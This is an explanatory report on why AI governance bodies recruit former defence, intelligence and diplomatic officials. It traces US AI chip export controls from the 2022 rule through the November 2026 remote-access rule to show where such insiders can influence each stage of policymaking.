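# National-Security and Foreign-Policy Insiders as Advisers on AI Governance

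## What counts as insider experience, and what AI governance advisers do

AI governance is the laws, technical standards, company policies and international agreements that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. AI safety nonprofits, think tanks, AI companies and government institutes all try to shape it, and all recruit people who used to work on policy in government, many of them from defence, intelligence and diplomacy.

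Rebecca Hersman, one such recruit, directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that counters weapons of mass destruction, until January 2025. She oversaw more than 2,200 people and over $2.4 billion in programmes there. She is now a senior research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organisation. According to GovAI's profile *Rebecca Hersman*, she also consults independently and works as an adjunct for RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which do much of their research for the US government. Her earlier career was in weapons policy and crisis management, not AI, so most of what she brings to GovAI must be something other than AI expertise.

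### The four assets

An insider is someone who has worked in government, or directly for it, at a body that makes or carries out policy. An adviser counsels an organisation or government on policy but has no power to decide it. Hersman is an insider because of her past posts, and she now holds advisory ones.

Insiders bring four assets, in very different proportions. Procedural knowledge is knowing how government reaches decisions, including who drafts them, who must agree, by when, and under which legal power. Subject knowledge is understanding what the policy is about, such as how developers train a model or how a nuclear command system handles a false alarm. Contacts are working relationships with current officials who will take a call or read a draft. Standing is the trust that officials place in a person because of their past posts. It can include a security clearance, though a clearance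 goes inactive unless an employer with classified work sponsors it, which few nonprofits can do.

Contacts, the people who already know an adviser, are easy to confuse with standing, which leads strangers to listen to the adviser. For example, a new member of Congress will listen to a retired four-star general even if the two have never met.

*AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, names close equivalents of the first three as the skills that government AI jobs require. It also argues that carrying out a policy is often a bigger bottleneck than coming up with one. If that is right, procedural knowledge is what AI organisations are most likely to lack. However, the guide is recommending these careers, and it presents no measurements to support its judgement.

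### The machinery an insider is supposed to know

In the United States three bodies of people matter most: the White House, the agencies and Congress.

Several White House offices work on AI. The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president. The Office of Management and Budget oversees agencies' budgets and regulations, and has done much to shape how agencies buy and use AI. The National Security Council coordinates security policy across departments, usually through the interagency process, a series of meetings and written clearances. Officials from each department meet first at working level, then deputy secretaries, then cabinet members, and the president decides what they cannot resolve. Drafts circulate for comment at each stage, and a department that objects can delay a text for months. A former council staffer knows which office will object and what change of wording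 would satisfy it.

Presidents also set up bodies outside the usual hierarchy. In October 2026 Donald Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The reported charter, as described in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, draws vice chairs from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and gives the group 120 days to report. One of its tasks is to consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches. The task force can only recommend such a requirement, because creating one would take a new statute or a rule under an existing one.

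Congress gives an agency a power, and the agency writes the detailed rules, normally through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone, and must respond to the significant ones when it issues the final rule. Courts can strike the rule down if the agency skipped a required step or exceeded its power.

Export controls, the legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad, matter a great deal for AI because they cover advanced chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts its rules from the notice-and-comment requirement. The bureau often invites comments anyway, but sometimes only after a rule has taken effect, so a think tank that waits for the comment period can be too late. Someone who has worked on these rules knows to send the analysis while the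 departments are still debating the draft.

Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration set up as the US AI Safety Institute. It tests AI models and writes voluntary guidance but has no power to regulate.

Congress passes laws and controls federal spending. A bill goes first to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject, and most bills get no further. The rest must pass both chambers in identical form before going to the president to sign or veto. Members' personal staff cover every issue that reaches the office, while committee staff specialise and do more of the drafting. 80,000 Hours singles out the appropriations committees, which set agencies' budgets, as more important to AI policy than people often realise. The armed services committees also matter because their annual defence bill nearly always passes, so members attach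 other proposals to it.

In the United Kingdom, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology leads on AI, and Parliament passes the laws. Ministers settle positions between departments in Cabinet committees and by exchanging letters. In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, the Parliament and the Council of member governments amend and adopt them, and the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

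### What each kind of post gives

Nobody sees all of this machinery from one job.

Political appointees arrive and leave with a president. They set direction, so they know how the top of a department makes decisions, and they have standing and senior contacts. Most of those contacts belong to one party and lose their posts when the appointees do. Career civil servants stay through changes of administration and carry out policy. They usually have the most detailed procedural knowledge and contacts who keep their posts after an election, but few people outside their field have heard of them. Some people have been both, such as Alan Estevez, who has all four assets on chip controls. He spent 36 years at the Defense Department before he ran the Bureau of Industry and Security as an under secretary of commerce, according to CSET's profile *Alan Estevez*.

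Procedural knowledge is also specific to one government. Janet Egan, who co-wrote *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), was a director in the Australian prime minister's department before she joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Her experience of balancing security against economic policy carries over well enough to Washington, but knowing who signs what in Canberra is less useful there.

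Congressional staff know how to turn an idea into bill text and which member might sponsor it. Their jobs and contacts are almost always partisan. Anthropic's advisory council, for instance, includes a former national security adviser to the Republican Speaker of the House, according to Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*.

Military officers bring standing, which rises with rank, and they know how the armed forces plan, buy and use equipment. Whether they also know the subject depends on what they commanded. Diplomats know how governments negotiate and what each ally will want, and they have contacts abroad that few others can match. Some have also worked on AI. Daniel Remler spent three years at the State Department, where he led AI policy in the technology office and co-wrote the department's first technology diplomacy strategy, before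 CNAS hired him (CNAS 2025).

Intelligence analysts are practised at judging foreign capabilities from poor evidence. But much of what they know is secret, and their profession discourages them from recommending policy, so they may never have seen a rule through from draft to publication. Intelligence agencies also employ technical leaders, such as Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The OECD's profile *Adam Beaumont* records that he became interim director of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the security risks of AI. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that his appointment would strengthen the institute's ties with the intelligence agencies, a benefit that would come more from his contacts and standing than from his technical skill.

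Researchers at government-funded centres are a borderline case. Federal agencies pay these centres for analysis, so researchers who do that work count as having worked directly for government. They tend to know the subject well and to know the offices that commissioned the research, but to see little of what happens to it afterwards. People often move between these centres and government during their careers.

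### The forms that advice takes

The lightest commitment is a seat on an advisory board or council. In October 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, named the founding members of its board, including Estevez. It is often unclear what such bodies do, but the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has described the work of one of its own in some detail. Its project on AI in nuclear command, control and communications has an executive committee that includes Hersman, two retired generals and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. According to the institute's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026), the committee checks that the research questions matter to people who run such systems, serves as the main link to senior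 officials, helps arrange briefings and tests the recommendations before their release. By June 2026 the committee had met twice on its own, once online and once for a full day, and the project had held a plenary session with 83 participants.

Part-time fellows and adjunct advisers work more closely with the staff. The same institute added five in April 2025 (*IST Announces New Cyber, AI Adjunct Advisors*, 2025). One was Rob Knake, a principal at a cybersecurity consultancy who had been the first deputy national cyber director at the White House.

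AI companies have recently created senior posts for individual advisers. In May 2026 Anthropic made James Baker its "strategist-in-residence", to lead analysis of how AI is affecting US institutions and competition with China. He had run the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's long-range strategy office, from 2015 to 2025, according to Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026). In November OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former US army secretary. The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026) reports that he will advise the company's leaders and help its teams understand what security organisations need. Unlike Baker's analytical post, Driscoll's job is largely to help governments adopt AI.

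A policy lead on staff has the heaviest workload. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonprofit, hired Leigh Nolan as policy director after 14 years in national security posts at the White House, the Pentagon and the State Department. IAPS's *Leigh Nolan Appointed as Policy Director* describes her job as connecting research with policy and building relationships across government, industry and expert circles. Companies have the same kind of post. OpenAI, for example, has a head of national security policy, whom Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026) quotes on the training of analysts and soldiers. Newer nonprofits such as the Frontier Security Institute have also put former officials into management.

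Government institutes, in turn, recruit advisers from outside government. In April 2024, the US AI Safety Institute made Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, a senior adviser, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*.

Many advisers hold several of these positions at once, so a single job title is a poor guide to whose interests they have in mind. Baker is also a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, according to CFR's profile *Jim Baker*. Estevez advises the law firm Covington & Burling and sits on the board of a critical minerals company, according to ARC Shipping's profile *Alan Estevez*. Joel Meyer, another member of the CSET board, works for Anthropic on its business with civilian federal agencies.

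### Where advice stops

Advice can become lobbying. Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbyist is broadly someone whom a client pays to make more than one lobbying contact, and who spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A lobbying contact means approaching a senior official, a member of Congress or congressional staff about a law, rule or programme. Testimony at a hearing and comments on a proposed rule do not count. An adviser can therefore rewrite a nonprofit's proposal, say which office will object, and coach the colleague who will present it, all without registering. Advisers who act as a link to senior officials, as the nuclear committee's members do, come closer to lobbying.

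Some former officials take jobs whose purpose is to influence government. Alex Tiersky, once a director on the National Security Council staff, has a background much like Nolan's, but he was hired to run advocacy towards Congress and the executive branch. His employer, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which announced the hire, is a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks.

Board members have more power than advisers because they vote on decisions that bind the company, whereas it can ignore a strategist-in-residence. In June 2024, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency until earlier that year, joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee, according to Fortune (2024).

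Critics called that appointment an example of the "revolving door", the movement of people between government posts and organisations that try to influence government. Stavroula Pabst, a reporter for Responsible Statecraft, took it as a sign of a more militarised future for OpenAI. Driscoll's move was even quicker. *Ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll joins OpenAI* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the White House confirmed his resignation on 31 August 2026 and OpenAI announced his hiring on 2 November. Regulatory capture is a graver charge, that regulation has come to serve the interests of those it regulates at the public's expense. A list of job changes is enough to show a revolving door, but showing capture requires finding rules that came out differently because of it.

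### Hard cases

A fellow who spends one year in a Senate office while an outside programme pays her salary is an insider, since she worked in a place that makes law. She has time to learn how a bill is drafted, but often not to see one pass. She learns the habits of only one office, makes a few friends among staff who may soon move on, and gains hardly any standing.

A scholar who has testified a dozen times but never served in government is not an insider, although he may well be the better adviser. He has subject knowledge, contacts among the committee staff who invite him, and standing from frequent invitations. But he has not taken part in the work between hearings, when staff bargain over clauses and departments send in their objections. Procedural knowledge is therefore the hardest asset to acquire without serving.

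A retired admiral who never handled technology policy still meets the definition, so an adviser can qualify as an insider without expertise in AI governance. He knows the Navy's procedures and can get a meeting, but he may know little more than a layman about a Commerce Department chip rule. Some retired officers of similar rank do have AI experience, such as Jack Shanahan, one of the retired generals on the nuclear committee, who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

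The last type is the AI researcher who spends a year at a government testing institute, though Paul Christiano stayed longer. He had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, before he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. He remained as a senior technical adviser after it became CAISI. He is an insider, but he gained his subject knowledge before he entered government. His government work added experience of testing models for capabilities that bear on national security, as the OpenAI Foundation describes it. That is a narrow part of what government does, and it is fairly distant from rulemaking or drafting bills. In September 2026 he joined the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, as Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported, so at OpenAI he is now an insider with a vote and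 no longer only an adviser.

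## What an insider can do at each stage of making a policy

Political scientists usually divide policymaking into five stages. Different people control the text at each stage, so inside experience helps in different ways.

| Stage | What people decide | Who writes the text | Main documents | Trace an adviser may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Which problems officials spend time on | White House and agency staff, commissions, think tanks | Memos, commission reports, speeches | A memo, or a phrase in a speech |
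| Formulation | What the policy will do, and under which legal power | Agency lawyers and specialists, or committee staff for a bill | Options papers, drafts, comments from other departments | A changed clause or number |
| Adoption | Whether the text becomes binding, and from when | Staff who prepare the final text for a president, secretary or Congress to approve | Decision memos, final rules, statutes | An effective date or an exemption |
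| Implementation | How the text applies to real cases | Licensing officers, enforcement agents, budget staff | Licences, guidance notes, budgets, penalties | A budget line or a guidance note |
| Revision | Whether to keep, amend or drop the policy | The same agency under old or new leaders, or Congress | Amending rules, audits, hearing records | A clause that survives or comes back |

US export controls on AI chips have been through all five stages, some more than once. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes its rules with its reasons, and several of the people involved have talked about their work, so readers can follow this policy from the first proposals to where it stood in late 2026.

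### Agenda-setting: the years before 2022

Agenda-setting determines which few problems officials take up out of the hundreds they could be working on at any time. The best-known account is the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews in and around the US federal government. Kingdon described three streams that mostly run separately. Problems come to officials' notice through crises, statistics and complaints. Specialists develop proposals slowly, and may work on one for years before anyone in power wants it. Politics changes with elections, the public mood and new appointments. Now and then a pressing problem or a political change opens a policy window, a chance for a proposal to advance. People whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs then push a solution they already had before the window closes, which can happen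 within weeks.

Some opportunities to shape policy come on a timetable, such as the annual defence bill or the first months of a new administration. Former officials know when staff start writing for these, which is usually long before the public hears anything. They also know what a usable proposal looks like, often a page or two naming the legal power and the office that would act. Serving officials can also read intelligence that most outside advisers cannot.

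Kingdon found that presidents, their appointees and members of Congress largely set the agenda, while specialists have more effect on the options those leaders choose from. If he is right, an adviser at a nonprofit will seldom create the opportunity for a new policy, and can help most by having a finished proposal ready when one arises.

The proposals for chip controls were ready well before there was an opportunity to adopt them. Saif Khan, who had trained in physics and law, wrote a series of detailed reports on export controls and the chip supply chain as a research fellow at CSET. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body created by Congress, recommended tighter controls on the machines that make advanced chips. One of its commissioners, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET. He joined the White House that year. So did Tarun Chhabra, another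 former CSET researcher, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council. Khan also became a director at the council, according to his profile at the Institute for Progress, the think tank where he now works.

The change of administration that opened the policy window also put people who had worked on the proposals into office. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. The earlier aim had been to stay a couple of generations ahead. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, a WIRED article on the origins of the controls, quotes the line. Agenda-setting typically leaves this kind of evidence. The phrase shows that the aim had changed, but any of several people could have supplied it.

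### Formulation: the rule of October 2022 and its repair

Formulation turns an aim into text that people can obey and officials can enforce. BIS drafts export control rules, and officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments comment. Someone who has been through this process can often guess which points are still open without seeing the draft.

Alan Estevez took over BIS in the spring of 2022 and soon began hearing from White House officials. He recalls a breakfast with Chhabra and Matheny, and says that he and Chhabra "argued all the time", although they wanted to move in the same direction. According to *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble*, the White House wanted to control a longer list of items than Commerce did. Much of the formulation stage consists of arguments like this between people who share an aim, and outsiders rarely hear them.

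An insider also knows which legal instruments are available. BIS can tell a named company by letter that it needs a licence for certain goods, which is much quicker than the new law on AI chips that someone outside government might have called for. It sent such letters to Nvidia and AMD, the two leading American designers of AI chips, in August 2022. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, dates the first public disclosure to 1 September. BIS issued the general rule on 7 October as an interim final rule, which can take effect before comments come in.

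The rule's aim was clear, but one of its thresholds left a gap. The rule covered chips that had a processing power score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS calculated the score by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so the rule didn't cover it.

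BIS closed that gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the data-rate condition. The revision also extended the restrictions to countries in the Middle East and to overseas companies headquartered in China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Finding the gap in the first version took someone who knew how easily a designer can slow one part of a chip and leave the rest alone, which procedural knowledge would not have revealed.

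Companies sometimes see drafts too. In early 2026 Commerce showed Nvidia the conditions it planned to attach to chip sales in China. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told members of Congress that the company then asked Chinese customers for feedback. Alibaba and ByteDance were among those that supplied edits. At the request of Jeffrey Kessler, who now runs BIS, Teter joined a call with US agencies to explain the Chinese firms' position. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports this from a House committee's summary of his testimony. Teter needed no government post to get a hearing, because his employer sells the chips. It is unclear whether Commerce accepted any of the edits.

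### Adoption: timing, and a route round the process

At the adoption stage, someone with authority approves the text. Congress may pass a statute, a president may sign an order, such as the 2023 executive order on AI, or an agency head may issue a rule. Little of the wording changes this late, but dates and exemptions still can. A former official will know what happens if signing is delayed by a month.

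The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 shows how much a rule's timing can matter. To manage the spread of computing power worldwide, the Biden administration required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. BIS published the rule on 15 January, five days before Donald Trump took office. Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

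The delay gave companies time to prepare, but it also let the new administration drop the rule before most of its requirements applied. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) reported that the 2022 rule, by contrast, made firms suspend some activities in China immediately unless they obtained exemptions. That rule had been in force for more than two years by the next change of president.

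Sara McNaughton was on the BIS team that wrote the diffusion rule. She spent about three weeks in the Middle East discussing the spread of AI with governments there, and she later joined a consulting firm that advises AI companies. In her talk *AI National Security Policy* (McNaughton, 2025), she said that the Biden administration had learned some lessons too slowly and that the Trump administration was repeating the process. Her main advice was that a rule has to be practical for companies to follow. She has first-hand experience of the drafting, though her new clients would also benefit from simpler rules.

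Nvidia bypassed the usual process. The 2022 controls had caught the company off guard and its lobbyists had struggled in Washington, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then began dealing directly with Trump. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best. Khan had published an assessment of such sales on 7 December, one of two that the Institute for Progress released that autumn and winter on selling more advanced chips to China. He had worked on this subject at the White House and had been the commerce secretary's principal adviser on AI policy, but he had no say in the decision, which Trump made after hearing from Huang.

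Trump's decision still needed a legal text. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for these chips and began reviewing applications case by case. The rule limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. It also requires Chinese buyers to screen their customers to keep prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely. Officials who know licensing could affect conditions like these even though they had no part in the decision to sell.

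### Implementation: licences, guidance and a missing signature

Once a rule is in force, officials must apply it to particular firms and shipments. They grant or refuse licences, answer exporters' questions, investigate smuggling and ask Congress for money. BIS does this with a small staff. Alex Palmer reported in the New York Times Magazine in 2023 that its budget for 2022 was just over $140 million and that it had about 350 agents and officers.

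A former official knows ways to influence this work that outsiders often overlook. For example, the appropriations committees accompany each spending bill with a report on how agencies should use the money, and a sentence in that report can get a bureau a team of chip specialists. Most of the report's instructions are not legally binding, but agencies usually follow them because they will need the same committees' approval the next year.

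An insider can also shape policy through guidance on how existing rules apply. In 2009 BIS advised that renting out computing power did not fall under its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a note to the law firm's clients, calls the advice widely cited. The advice helped leave Chinese companies free to rent advanced chips abroad that they could not buy. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an Institute for Progress estimate that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

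Officials also interpret new rules in public, and exporters listen closely. Twenty days after the October 2022 rule, Estevez discussed it at a think-tank event, transcribed in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). An adviser who has worked in licensing will know what to ask there, since a vague answer about one type of customer may determine the outcome of hundreds of applications.

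The H200 licences show that approvals alone can give a misleading picture of a policy's results for months. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. The administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee data reported by Reuters. But *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in mid-July that China had received only a "very small quantity". Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October, according to a Reuters story carried by the Ukrainian site izvestia.kiev.ua.

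In the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, the obstacle was at the top of a department. BIS began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. Several departments wanted it on the Entity List, the government's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified US goods. According to *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, August and November 2026, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler held it up each time. The account rests on six unnamed sources, and a Commerce spokesperson denied part of it.

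Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on television that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had supported listing Megaspeed for months, but that Commerce "has the pen", according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The rules let a committee of departments add a company to the list by majority vote, but Commerce still has to publish the listing. That gives Commerce more power than an outsider would infer from the voting rule alone.

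### Revision: November 2026

A scandal broke the deadlock. Huang resigned in mid-November over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence suspects of spying for China, which China denies. Technology companies lost nearly $1 trillion in market value in one day. Bessent had been pressing for tighter controls for months, and the crisis "commanded Trump's attention", according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). The administration issued a new rule hours before Bessent and Trump left for Asia, where they were due to hold talks with China. This closely fits Kingdon's account, because the proposal waited inside government until a crisis made the president want it.

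In the announcement *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies usually present a rule as their own work even when another department has forced it on them. WilmerHale's lawyers took the wording as a sign of how divided the government had been.

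Under the rule, data centres outside the United States that use advanced American chips now need a licence to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million on BIS's scale of processing power, added up across all the chips, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100s. According to WilmerHale, the diffusion rule had let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence as a small order. The new rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some companies headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved organisations.

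The same rule formally rescinded the diffusion rule, which the administration had said 18 months earlier it would not enforce. The new rule took effect on 19 November, and Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List the following week.

As of early December 2026, the United States still bars sales of Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell generation, to China. Nvidia may sell H200s there with a licence, but it has stopped doing so, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive gave no reason and did not say whether the halt is permanent.

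The new limits on renting may not survive a court challenge. BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, but Congress has not passed it. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require technology that verifies where a chip is. Reuters reports that Congress may add it to the annual defence bill, and that Nvidia opposes it.

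### Whether the stages hold, and where policies get stuck

Critics of the five-stage model, most prominently the political scientist Paul Sabatier, say that real policies rarely follow this order and that the model does not explain what moves a policy from one stage to the next. The chip controls support the first criticism. Trump adopted the H200 policy before BIS had written its terms. The diffusion rule stayed on the books, unenforced, for a year and a half. For the 2023 revision, officials had to return to formulation to work out new thresholds. The stages are better treated as a list of jobs, several of which may be under way at once. An adviser who helps to draft a rule should already ask who will issue licenses under it and whether the next president could drop it.

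80,000 Hours claims in its guide that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas. It uses "implementation" broadly, to include getting the details right, handling disputes between agencies and drafting language that holds up. Much of that work falls under formulation or adoption on the list. The chip case fits the claim in this broad sense. People had proposed the main idea by 2021, and most of the difficulty since then has come from details and disagreements between departments.

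Older evidence supports the narrow claim that policies fail after adoption. In *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California, which had money and broad support but created few jobs. They counted 70 separate agreements that the programme needed. If each had a 95 per cent chance of success and all were independent, the chance of getting all 70 would be about 3 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, it would be slightly under half. The calculation shows why a policy that nobody opposes can still stall, though it overstates the risk, because officials can try again after a refusal and one agreement often makes the next easier.

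During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and that such a system grows over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to depart from the agreed rules. Smuggling is also a problem for today's controls. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, including servers with Nvidia chips.

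But several of the worst failures in the chip case arose elsewhere. The A800 escaped the controls because of how BIS had drafted the thresholds. Chinese firms could rent chips abroad partly because BIS may not have had legal power over rentals. The diffusion rule ended because a new president did not want it. Even the guide's own example, the opioid laws that Congress passed in 2016 and 2018, is doubtful. Those laws mainly addressed prescriptions when illegal fentanyl was driving up deaths, and carrying them out more efficiently would not have corrected that mistake.

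Much of the dispute over Megaspeed was about the policy itself, although the case looks like the clearest failure of implementation. Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war, according to Caputo and Curi. Huang had long argued that selling China less powerful chips keeps it dependent on American technology. Knowing the procedure does not settle that kind of disagreement. Bessent and his allies ran the Treasury, the State Department and the Pentagon, and had as much inside knowledge and as good contacts as anyone, but they still needed months and a scandal to prevail.

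This evidence suggests that ideas are rarely enough, but not that implementation is usually the obstacle. An organisation choosing an adviser has to work out where its own proposal is stuck. A former licensing officer can help with a rule that exporters find unclear, but she can do little if the president opposes it.

### Three questions to ask of any claim of influence

People who worked on a policy tend to remember their own part in it best, and their later employers have reasons to repeat their account. Three questions help to check that account.

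The best evidence that an insider changed a policy's text is two versions of the document with a different clause in each, and a record of who asked for the change. Official attributions are the next best. The BIS statement on the November 2026 rule is strong evidence that the Treasury and the National Security Council determined the text, although it names no individuals. Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick* reported Bessent's remark that his deputy had been "pushing this for months", which documents the pressure but does not show who wrote which paragraph.

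The evidence on the 2022 rule is weaker. Estevez, who ran the bureau that issued it, said Chhabra and Matheny were in the early discussions. Several former officials told WIRED that Chhabra's bureaucratic skill was central to making the strategy happen. He now leads national security policy at Anthropic, which supports strong chip controls. Ambrose called Sullivan an architect of the rule, and Sullivan told Tina Nguyen in an interview that the controls were among the administration's most important moves. These accounts make it likely that these men influenced the rule, but they don't connect any of them to a particular clause. The public record shows Khan's reports and the posts he held, and from these it is reasonable to guess that his research shaped the rule.

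Further controls of some kind were likely whoever joined the White House in 2021, because the first Trump administration had already restricted sales to Huawei and to China's largest chipmaker, SMIC. If the insiders had any effect, it would have been on the timing and on the decision to restrict a whole country's access, where earlier measures had targeted companies. It is also hard to credit any one insider, because several people were pushing for similar controls and another might have achieved the same result.

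One way to check whether it matters who holds a post is to compare the same office under different people. BIS tightened the controls on China under Estevez and loosened some of them under Kessler. That suggests the officeholder matters, but the president also changed, which may account for most of the difference. In the November 2026 episode, months of pressure achieved little before the scandal. Even so, a new rule could hardly have appeared within days of Huang's resignation if officials had not already been working on the problem.

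The core of the 2022 rule has survived for four years and a change of party, although the presumption against licences for chips like the H200 has gone. Companies never had to comply with most of the diffusion rule. The November 2026 rule partly revived its purpose, again using licences to control how much computing power foreign data centres can offer. One law firm's note on the new rule is titled *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

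A less famous rule has fared better than the diffusion rule. On 16 January 2025, a day after the diffusion rule, BIS published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which sets out how chip factories can show that a design comes from a trustworthy company. BIS wrote that it was responding to requests from the public, so people outside government had some effect on the rule. The Trump administration kept it. In April 2026 BIS extended one of the rule's deadlines (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), and in November it based further restrictions on the same categories of approved and authorised designers.

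## Why AI safety organisations hire former officials

In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, set up a Washington offshoot, the Frontier Security Institute (FSI), and put former officials in charge. CAIS wants FSI to be a "translation layer" between the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and the people in the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress who buy, govern and use it. Dan Hendrycks, CAIS's director, gave his reason in the announcement, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026): "Frontier AI is now a national security technology."

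The case for hiring former officials has four premises. Security institutions increasingly make the decisions on frontier AI. Outsiders struggle to learn how those institutions work and to win their trust. The dangers of AI, such as stolen models, help with building weapons, and rivals who cheat on an agreement, resemble problems that security officials have handled before. And both political parties listen to former officials. CAIS, career advisers and former officials each argue for some of these premises, and an organisation can accept some without accepting the others. For example, a nonprofit could think AI is quite unlike older threats and still hire a former official because she knows the institutions' procedures.

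### Whom the Frontier Security Institute hired

FSI's executive director, Isaac "Ike" Harris, spent 23 years as a US Navy surface warfare officer and commanded a destroyer. He then advised the defence secretary on China and technology security, and was the Republicans' technology lead on the staff of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, according to ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*. The chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, worked in the federal government for nearly two decades and was acting secretary of commerce, heading the department that writes the chip export rules. The research director, Aaron Frank, is a social scientist from RAND.

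The Frontier Security Institute has since named 14 fellows, who will advise on its assessments, wargames and briefings. Harris said of them, "They've sat on the other side of the table." Gabriella Carney led interagency work on export controls for chips and AI at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Alexander Rubin ran the CIA's analysis of Chinese technology, and James Olson was a CIA analyst for 34 years. Others include a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, a wargame designer, a former destroyer captain and a doctoral student who researches US-China technology competition.

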